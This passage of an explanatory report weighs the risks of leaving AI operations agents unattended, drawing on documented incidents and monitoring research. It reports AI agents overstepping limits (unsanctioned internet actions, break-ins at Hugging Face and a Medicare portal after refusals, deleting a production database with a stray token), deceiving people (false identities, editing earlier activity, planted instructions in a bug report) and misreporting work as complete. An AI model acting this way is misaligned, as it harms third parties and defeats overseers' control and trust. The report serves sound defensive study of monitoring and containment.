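In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 interacting with six agents that had email and chat accounts. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so many of the failures involved an adversary. The table separates some of the cases by the purpose of the request.

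| Request | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a public post about the previous day | Benign | The agent publicises the existence of a secret that a researcher had asked it to keep |
| A researcher asks about politically sensitive news | Benign | The model provider's interface cuts off the answer with an "unknown error" |
| A researcher asks one agent to teach another to download papers | Benign | The agents work out how their machines differ and succeed |
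| The owner reminds two agents to check their email | Benign | One warns the other about a researcher's suspicious requests, and they agree to be more careful |
| A non-owner asks an agent to delete an email | Adversarial | The agent resets its own mail software, but the email stays on the provider's server |
| A non-owner asks an agent to keep monitoring a file | Adversarial | The agent starts two scripts that never end and reports that the setup is complete |
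| A non-owner asks two agents to answer each other's messages | Adversarial | They continue for at least nine days and use about 60,000 tokens |
| A non-owner sends ten emails with large attachments | Adversarial | The mail server stops working, and the agent never warns its owner about the storage it is using |

The benign requests caused fairly minor harm, but an honest person could have made some of the adversarial ones. A technician could ask an operations agent to monitor a file, and the agent might leave the same endless scripts running. At the data centre, those scripts could fill a disk weeks later, when nobody remembered the request. The cut-off answers also suggest that a fault or restriction at the model's provider could stop an unattended agent halfway through a repair.

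The study is limited evidence about unattended operation because people initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely planned work for their later wake-ups, even when told to act autonomously. In one apparent runaway, an owner shut down an agent called Flux because it seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another agent, but a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### The UK institute's July 2026 runs

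*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 test runs in which agents using seven different models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run.

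In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical paper, which indicates that the agent had mistaken an unrelated project for part of its task.

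Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection either. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a very hard task. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

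These results may not carry over to operations agents. AISI's agents were told to attack a target, and AISI cannot say how far they recognised that they were acting against real people. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. An agent that repairs storage has a different goal and may have no internet access. But it will also meet faults that it cannot fix by the permitted route, and in AISI's runs some models kept looking for another route.

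The agent in the most serious case also hid instructions in a public bug report, where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them. An agent can therefore become an outside attacker to another company even if nobody has hijacked it.

### An outage caused by conventional automation

Automated systems were causing outages long before companies gave language models access to those systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces a large failure in October 2025 to a timing fault in conventional software. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into network addresses.

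A program called the Planner regularly produced a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its list was newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly while a second applied a much newer list and started a clean-up process to delete old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, then replaced the new list with its old one. The clean-up process deleted that old list while it was in use, so DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

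The failure began at 23:48. Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 00:38 and restored the records by 02:25, but other services did not fully recover until the following afternoon. One reason was that the system managing physical servers had built up a backlog too large to process, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived, and engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks could remove.

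This outage did far more damage than the one that affected Cost Explorer. It shows that automation without any AI can act on outdated information, delete something still in use and respond to misleading readings. But the Enactor could only take actions its programmers had written, so it could not search unrelated files for a token, as the agent at PocketOS did, or write to a stranger under a false name.

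### Four causes

These cases suggest four causes of harm without an attacker, and more than one can contribute to the same accident. A mistaken belief here means that the agent's commands depend on something untrue about the system.

| Cause | Example at the data centre | Documented case | Does it occur in conventional automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about the system | A faulty sensor reads too cold, so the agent raises the set-point | AISI's agent takes an unrelated project for part of its task | Yes, as with the Enactor's outdated check |
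| Excessive permission | An agent that only needs to restart servers can also erase their disks | The engineer's role at AWS, and the token at PocketOS | Yes, as with a clean-up process able to delete the list in use |
| An instruction lost over a long run | At 04:00 the agent restarts a server that a technician told it at 18:00 to leave alone | A laboratory agent loses its record of a suspicious user | Yes, if a program fails to save a setting, but its coded rules remain |
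| Pursuit of a goal by forbidden means | The agent uses a technician's password to complete a repair | AISI's agent invents identities to get its code accepted | Only if programmers have written the forbidden route into the code |

An instruction can disappear because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation becomes too long, the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary, which may omit the technician's instruction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each summary has a 98% chance of retaining it, independently of the others. After 50 summaries, the chance that it remains is:

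0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Before OpenClaw compresses the conversation, it prompts the agent to save important information, but the model still has to identify what is important. A standing rule is less likely to be lost if it is in the operating instructions, which OpenClaw gives the model at every turn.

Agents can also fail to carry information from one conversation to another. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent became suspicious of a researcher and refused further requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the owner's display name, and the agent accepted the false identity because it could no longer see the earlier warning signs. That test involved an adversary, but an honest technician's warning could be lost in the same way.

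None of the production accidents clearly happened because a rule had dropped out of the agent's instructions. PocketOS's agent could quote the rule against destructive commands after the deletion, which suggests that it still had the rule.

Backup sensors and narrower permissions may not stop an agent that pursues its goal by forbidden means, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

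### Amazon's explanation and the insider view

Amazon's argument about prevention is strong, because a narrower role would have protected Cost Explorer whatever Kiro proposed. Similarly, a token limited to web domains would have protected PocketOS's database. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such broad access to production systems should require peer review, "AI or not".

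However, permission to delete an environment does not by itself delete anything. The risk has two parts:

P(damage) = P(harmful action is possible) × P(agent takes it | it is possible)

Amazon's explanation concerns the excessive permissions, and the insider view adds the agent's behaviour. An experienced engineer with the same permissions might hesitate before deleting a live environment, or ask a colleague. If an agent is less likely to do so, granting it excessive permissions is more dangerous than granting them to the engineer. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published the figures needed to check this.

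The deletion at PocketOS shows that an agent can use access that nobody meant to give it. PocketOS had not given the agent a token for deleting volumes, but the agent found one. A list of the permissions the company had deliberately granted would therefore have understated what the agent could do. Defenders have to count every credential the agent can reach, much as they would for a dishonest employee.

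Amazon's remedy also supports unattended operation less than its explanation might suggest. After the outage, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, but an unstaffed data centre has nobody on duty overnight to do the review.

These cases justify listing the agent itself as a possible source of harm, whether or not it counts as an insider. This may change little for an agent that can only restart three named services, because its permissions already limit the damage. It matters much more for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, search a file system and reach the internet. The owner of such an agent also has to remove stray credentials, restrict outgoing connections and make deletions reversible.

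### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

To learn how often agents cause damage, a company would need to know:

accident rate = harmful runs / all runs

Accident reports omit uneventful runs and some harmful ones, so they can't show how often agents cause damage. Two accidents in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 1 in 500, while two in 10 million would be 1 in 5 million. The reports on the AWS and PocketOS outages do not give the number of comparable tasks that agents completed safely.

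The count of accidents is unreliable too. The AI Incident Database collects several reports on the Kiro outage, including the blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), so counting reports would overstate the number of accidents. Smaller accidents may never reach the news. In the support forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo wrote that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a database and replaced it with an empty one. Nobody appears to have verified the claim publicly.

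AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Its figures imply nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. But these rates come from a hacking exercise with safeguards off, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

Even if a company knew how often agents cause accidents, it would also need the rate for engineers and ordinary scripts doing similar work under the same permissions. Without that rate, it could not tell whether replacing them with an agent had made accidents more likely.

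The data centre's owner could start by counting every run, but a short record without accidents proves little. The agent wakes 840 times in 30 unstaffed nights. If each run had the same independent chance p of causing an accident, the highest rate still consistent with a clean month at 95% confidence would satisfy:

(1 − p)⁸⁴⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1 in 280, or roughly one accident every ten nights.

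## Can automated monitoring detect misbehaviour in time?

A month without accidents is still compatible with one every ten nights, so the data centre's owner has to plan for an accident that begins while everyone is asleep. The damage depends largely on how long it takes to notice the harm (the time to detection, T_d) and then to stop it (the time to containment, T_c). If an agent takes r harmful actions an hour and each does the same amount of harm, h, the total harm is:

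H = h × r × (T_d + T_c)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 20 customer disk snapshots an hour. If a monitor detects this after six hours and stopping the agent takes another hour, customers lose 140 snapshots. An agent working ten times as fast would delete 1,400 in the same period. At the original speed, detecting the deletions after one hour instead of six would reduce the loss to 40.

The formula suits harm that builds up steadily. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the database in nine seconds, so an alarm one minute later would have been too late to prevent the loss. In a server hall, raising the temperature set-point does little damage until the servers exceed their temperature limit.

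### A hundred false alarms for each true one

A monitor can shorten both intervals only if somebody, or some software, acts on its alarms. Suppose a fleet of agents takes 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. On an average day it produces:

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

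P(harmful | alarm) ≈ 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave about one false alarm for each true one.

The defender has an advantage when misbehaviour takes many steps, because the monitor needs to catch only one. If it detects just 30% of harmful actions, independently of one another, its chance of catching at least one in 20 is:

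1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.999

A long attack gives a monitor several chances to detect it, while a single destructive command gives it only one. For long attacks, a company could therefore accept a less sensitive monitor that raises fewer false alarms. However, the chances may not be independent, because a monitor that misses one step may miss similar steps for the same reason.

### Notify, pause or block

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. If the 100,000 actions are spread evenly over the day, about 58 false alarms will occur between 18:00 and 08:00. A monitor that can only send notifications will send about 58 of them, and the agent will carry on until somebody responds.

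A monitor that pauses the agents can contain harm without a person present, but it raises a false alarm roughly every 14 minutes. If only a person can lift a pause, the agents will on average stop for the night at about 18:14. A second automated check could lift most of the pauses. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about one false alarm a day remains and overall detection falls to 94%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

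Blocking stops the suspicious action and lets the agent continue with other work. The monitor must decide on each action before it takes effect. At one second per check, 100,000 actions a day would need almost 28 hours of checking. A refusal can also leave a repair half finished, or lead a persistent agent to try another route.

The owner can avoid much of this by having the monitor block only actions that change something. If only 500 of the daily actions do, the same monitor will wrongly block one of them every two days and spend about eight minutes a day on checks. Actions that only read data can also do harm, as when an agent copies a password, so they still need a monitor that can notify or pause.

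### The Hugging Face intrusion, hour by hour

The break-in at Hugging Face provides a real example of these intervals. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the following sequence of events, in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents in a hacking evaluation obtain administrator rights on a shared software server |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port scan, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
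| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find an unauthorised account and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face system first discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
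| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the dates of the attack. The evaluation group, working with a Redwood Research employee, examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. It dates the main message board to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July, and found that activity declined after many runs ended on 12 July. METR did not investigate OpenAI's detection and response, so the dates for those come from OpenAI's own account. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites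 unnamed sources who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was contained, which is consistent with OpenAI's dates.

Detection took eight days and seven hours from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. That figure understates the delay, because the alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nobody connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion until the next day. The intrusion had ended six days earlier, so OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to shorten it.

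In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

### Why the early alarms did not stop the agents

If the delay is measured from 26 June instead, the first alarm came within about 28 hours, so the monitoring tool performed fairly well, but the people who received its alarms did not stop the agents.

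An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the port scan to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. Port scans are normal in hacking tests, which probably made the alarm seem less serious.

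On 5 July the responders had much stronger evidence, but they treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. They rebuilt it, removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. The evaluations then resumed, and agents used a different weakness to get through the rebuilt server less than 47 hours after it came online.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. It adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed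 to act on them.

OpenAI has since defined who may pause an activity and is working on software that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood and has not published a false-alarm rate.

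The company's current targets allow a total of one hour between a flag and a pause, which would have helped only partly on 11 July. Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure, so a pause after an hour would have been too late to prevent that. But it would have come more than ten hours before an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers.

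### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending during an internal evaluation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around this. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

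OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review of past model activity begun after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, reports that OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 29 days later.

The email went to a public inbox. Staff found it the next day, a Friday, during a daily check, and officials began to verify it on the Monday. Services Australia, the agency responsible, reported the breach to the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

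The clearest signal was the series of refusals followed by a success. A rule that looked for this pattern might have caught the intrusion, even if it wasn't designed for AI agents. But the portal was an old system, and the government's monitoring did not detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why. OpenAI could have seen the same refusals in its agent's records, but found them only in the later review.

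The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. But the delay also affected the portal's defence, because until OpenAI emailed the government, officials had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used. When an agent harms somebody else's system, its operator therefore has to count the time until the victim learns of it, which was 84 days in this case.

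### Failures that produce no message

In both cases there was something to notice, but if a monitor breaks or a message is lost, the owner may receive nothing. OpenClaw suppresses "nothing to report" replies, so an owner used to this would assume that nothing had gone wrong overnight.

Messages between agents can also disappear. *Channel Fracture* (Liu, 2026) describes a working installation of the Hermes agent framework with five agents. An administrator agent created a scheduled job to store a report format in another agent's memory. Hermes switches off memory in scheduled jobs so that the jobs' prompts do not contaminate what the agent remembers about its users. The job ran and the sender's checks passed, but the other agent's memory stayed empty.

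The failure was visible in the job's output, which showed that the memory tool was unavailable, but nothing acted on it. Writing directly to the agent's database worked, as did asking the agent to save the information during an ordinary session.

Liu's remedy is to confirm, before sending information, that the recipient can store it under the conditions in which the job will run, and to read the stored information back afterwards. In a separate test with ten runs per scenario, information passed between agents arrived 87% to 94% intact without protection and 100% intact under Liu's protocol. The protocol's designer ran these trials and they were small, but reading the stored information back is sensible whatever the exact rates.

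At the data centre, a daytime agent might schedule a note to tell the night agent not to restart a server under repair. If the note never arrives but the daytime agent reports success, the night agent may restart the server at 02:00. Requiring the night agent to repeat the note back would expose the loss before the technicians went home.

A sign-of-life signal can reveal that a monitor has stopped working. Suppose the monitor sends a message to a separate machine every 30 minutes, and that machine raises an alarm after 70 minutes without one. The alarm will sound 40 to 70 minutes after the monitor fails. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, raising an alarm after every missing message would cause a false alarm about once every two days. Waiting for two consecutive missing messages, as the 70-minute limit does, reduces this to about once every 200 days but slows detection.

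The message should also contain something a stuck program cannot just repeat, such as the number of the latest log record and a fresh reading from a separate thermometer. Even then, the message shows only that the monitor is running. A harmless test event, such as a forbidden command sent to a dummy controller each evening, shows whether the monitor detects misbehaviour and whether its alarm reaches the right phone. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls in a similar way.

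### Logs elsewhere and decoy credentials

An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no command to change old ones. The software can also link the entries with a hash chain, as Tallam's does:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, and hᵢ is a short fingerprint computed from that record and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who changes record 500 must recalculate its fingerprint and every later one to keep the chain consistent. If another machine keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, the recalculated chain will not match it.

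On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read secrets that included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. This illustrates why the log and the monitor need their own machine and administrator account. METR also found that some agents had misrepresented small parts of their own transcripts, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

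A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Shah and Kathrotia note that even with a protected log, an agent may still act through an unrecorded channel or flood the log with events. They also assume that the software writing the records is honest.

Decoy credentials cause few false alarms. The owner leaves a realistic password or token where no legitimate program needs it, gives it no real permissions, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Almost every attempt deserves investigation, though a backup program or a curious technician may pick up the decoy by mistake. OpenAI's list of new safeguards includes "deception-based tripwires", a broader category that includes these decoys.

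A decoy credential might have helped in two of the documented cases. PocketOS's agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task, and OpenAI's agents collected and tested 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, the day before the intrusion. But a decoy only catches an agent that looks for access. It would not catch an agent acting on the false maintenance notice, because that agent raises the set-point with its own credential.

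### Auditing what passes between sessions

A command run at 03:00 can look normal in a list of tool calls because what caused it happened in an earlier session. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of information between the model's current context, its session history, its memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including reading a document, summarising a long conversation, saving a memory, taking an action and restoring an earlier state.

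Each record contains fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, labels for the material's source and trust level, the approval that applied, and the checks the software performed. The records link to one another, so an investigator at the data centre could trace the set-point command back through the checklist entry and the saved note to the customer's ticket. A monitor could use the same links much earlier, by flagging the scheduled job when the agent saves it at 18:00.

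Shah and Kathrotia describe three ways in which a transfer can go wrong:

- It can let in material that nobody has checked, such as the ticket's instructions.
- It can lose something when it rewrites material. In one benchmark they cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Merging old memories can also remove the limits on a claim's use, which happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.
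- It can restore an earlier state incompletely. In another study, leftover data on the model's server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after the software had abandoned a line of work.

The method was tested on 240 runs, half normal and half with deliberately introduced faults. The table compares the method's records with two ordinary kinds of log.

| Records available to the monitor | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
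|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed rules missed summaries that paraphrased a constraint until its meaning was lost, but a model detected most of them. The extra recording added only about 12 to 22 microseconds to most transfers. Each record took about 524 bytes, so 100,000 records a day would fill roughly 52 megabytes.

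These results are promising, but Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to expose them. They ran no tests on live infrastructure. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that runs 48 times a day would cause about one false alarm daily.

Other monitors that Baek and colleagues cite did much worse. One checked recorded runs against formal rules and caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and times. At that rate, the data centre would get 14 false alarms a day. In another study, off-the-shelf models looked for required steps that the agent had skipped, such as a check, and found at most 49% of the violations in coding and command-line work. Baek and colleagues add that the experiments they reviewed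 often don't record an agent's full state while it runs, which makes monitors harder to compare.

### How long each kind of harm allows

Automated monitoring can be fast enough for some harms at an unstaffed site and far too slow for others.

| Harm | Time available | Response that could be fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| A planted job saved at 18:00 for 03:00 | Nine hours | An automatic hold on the job when the agent saves it |
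| A hall that warms from 23 to 35 °C at 0.1 °C a minute | Two hours | Separate sensors and an automatic return to full cooling |
| A stolen credential that one agent shares with others | 26 minutes at Hugging Face | Automatic suspension of the credential |
| Deletion of a production database | Nine seconds at PocketOS | A block before the command, or a delay that makes the deletion reversible |

In the first two cases, a monitor that can only send alerts has a reasonable chance of working if somebody responds. In the third, it needs the power to pause the automation. In the last, it can only record the loss unless the owner has put an action gate or a delay in front of the command.

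## Would a person on duty do better?

Having a person on duty may not make a site safer, though much of the worry about unattended operation assumes that it does. When PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, a person watching a screen would have been no faster than an alarm. Psychologists began studying how people supervise automation long before language models existed, and their results cast doubt on the assumption too. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents that can move through a network faster than most people can respond.

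### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators are left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Both parts of that job are harder than they sound. Skills fade without practice, and people best recall the knowledge they use often. An operator who has run a plant by hand all evening also knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Someone who takes over from automation has to work this out during the emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

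Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster or weighs more measurements than a person can, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

Suppose the data centre's agent has repaired every routine storage fault for a year. At 03:00 it hands an engineer a fault it could not solve, on servers whose settings it has changed many times since the engineer last worked on them.

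Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience and earlier studies, not on an experiment of her own. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of it by putting 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, an engineer would probably still remember how to restart a server but might be slower to work out which one needed restarting.

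### Attention, alarms and misplaced trust

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about one in six double steps during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second. Monitoring an agent that nearly always behaves correctly through a quiet night is a fairly similar task, although control rooms are more varied than Mackworth's dial.

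Alarms are meant to relieve the operator of constant watching, but too many of them defeat that purpose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. An industry guideline, EEMUA 191, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as manageable. The fleet monitor that sends 58 false alarms between 18:00 and 08:00 averages one about every 14 minutes, which would meet that standard for an operator at a desk but would keep waking an engineer at home.

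People can also rely on automation too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some without. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the same events when it failed to mention them. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

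Trained operators may do better than the participants, who were students. But the aid in that experiment gave only short prompts, whereas an operations agent can fluently explain why the hall needs a higher set-point. Pasquini and colleagues also found that deceived agents' reports often contain true details.

### How often people approve an agent's request

Coding agents provide the most direct recent data. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't mean the users were careless. To judge an approver, a company would need to know how many harmful requests the person refused, which the 93% figure doesn't measure.

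Users also become less inclined to approve each action as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which an engineer can't do while asleep.

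Frequent requests also delay repairs at an unstaffed site. If the agent asks for approval ten times a night and each answer takes 20 minutes, the repairs wait a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the engineer may wake up ten times. After a week of this, the engineer would have a strong motive to approve everything or turn the requests off.

### An engineer on call

Companies that can't staff a control room all night often put someone on call. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives typical response times of five minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These are targets for people with a laptop nearby, and the repair starts only once they respond to the alert.

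The engineer may also be half asleep. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), Wertz, Ronda and colleagues had nine volunteers do additions right after waking from a full night's sleep. The volunteers did worse in the first minutes than at any point in the following 26 hours without sleep. Most of the impairment passed within about ten minutes. It is reasonable to ask an engineer who has just woken up to confirm an automatic shutdown, but it is much harder for them to decide at once whether a long and convincing repair plan is safe.

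A quick response can still be the wrong one, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026. The on-call staff who investigated the port scan were available and competent, but did not recognise what the agents' messages to one another meant.

### Sixteen minutes to the control network

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton argued for unattended defence in March 2026 on the grounds that an attack may be over before anyone can respond. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*, the firm put the 2025 average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system entered to another, at under 30 minutes. The firm wants companies to approve certain responses in advance, such as isolating a machine, blocking traffic or revoking access, and let software carry them out within set thresholds.

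Booz Allen followed this with laboratory tests on industrial equipment and published the results on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) describes an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models received the network's boundaries but no code or engineering documents. They met the objectives in all eight scenarios, and in one run a model went from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes.

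The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have. In another test, a model changed the wrong version of an operator's display, saw that nothing had happened, found the version in use and took over the control-room screen. It also discovered a gateway with live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The model noted that it could command those controllers and make the screens show false information at the same time. An operator on duty who trusted the screen would then be misled, as the operators at Natanz were.

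According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), firewalls, network separation and protection software delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting that reserved a motor for local control prevented the model from starting it remotely. In other cases, the models looked for another method or route.

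A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. The approvers expected the requests and wanted the tests to proceed, so the 16-minute run suggests that approval can be quick when somebody is ready to give it. It is weak evidence about an engineer who has to wake up, investigate and decide whether to refuse.

The tests have other limits. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* argues that the tests need independent replication before anyone generalises from them. Booz Allen also sells AI defence products, including one that lures attacking agents towards decoys. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports the company's claim that, in its own testing, coordinated measures against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%.

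Another security company, Frenos, tested whether ten unnamed models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of them produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos also regarded as frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The test covered only planning, and the models received information about their targets. In a real intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, attackers used Claude and GPT models to look for a route to the control systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt failed and that Dragos found no evidence of compromised operational systems.

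### The Swiss and Italian warnings

In November 2026, two governments reported that attackers were using AI agents against organisations in their countries. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre published its first confirmed cases on 24 November. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes tools that search for weaknesses, choose an attack, evaluate the result and plan the next step, often much faster than a person could. When one method fails, they switch to another known method.

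The bulletin states that every attack known to the agency had compromised the victim's IT systems. Two days later, the agency said that four of five attacks had succeeded, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. The agency may have learned of another case in the meantime. Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* reports that three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and that two of those three succeeded. The agency's director reported no major outages, so these cases do not show that AI agents disrupted any physical process.

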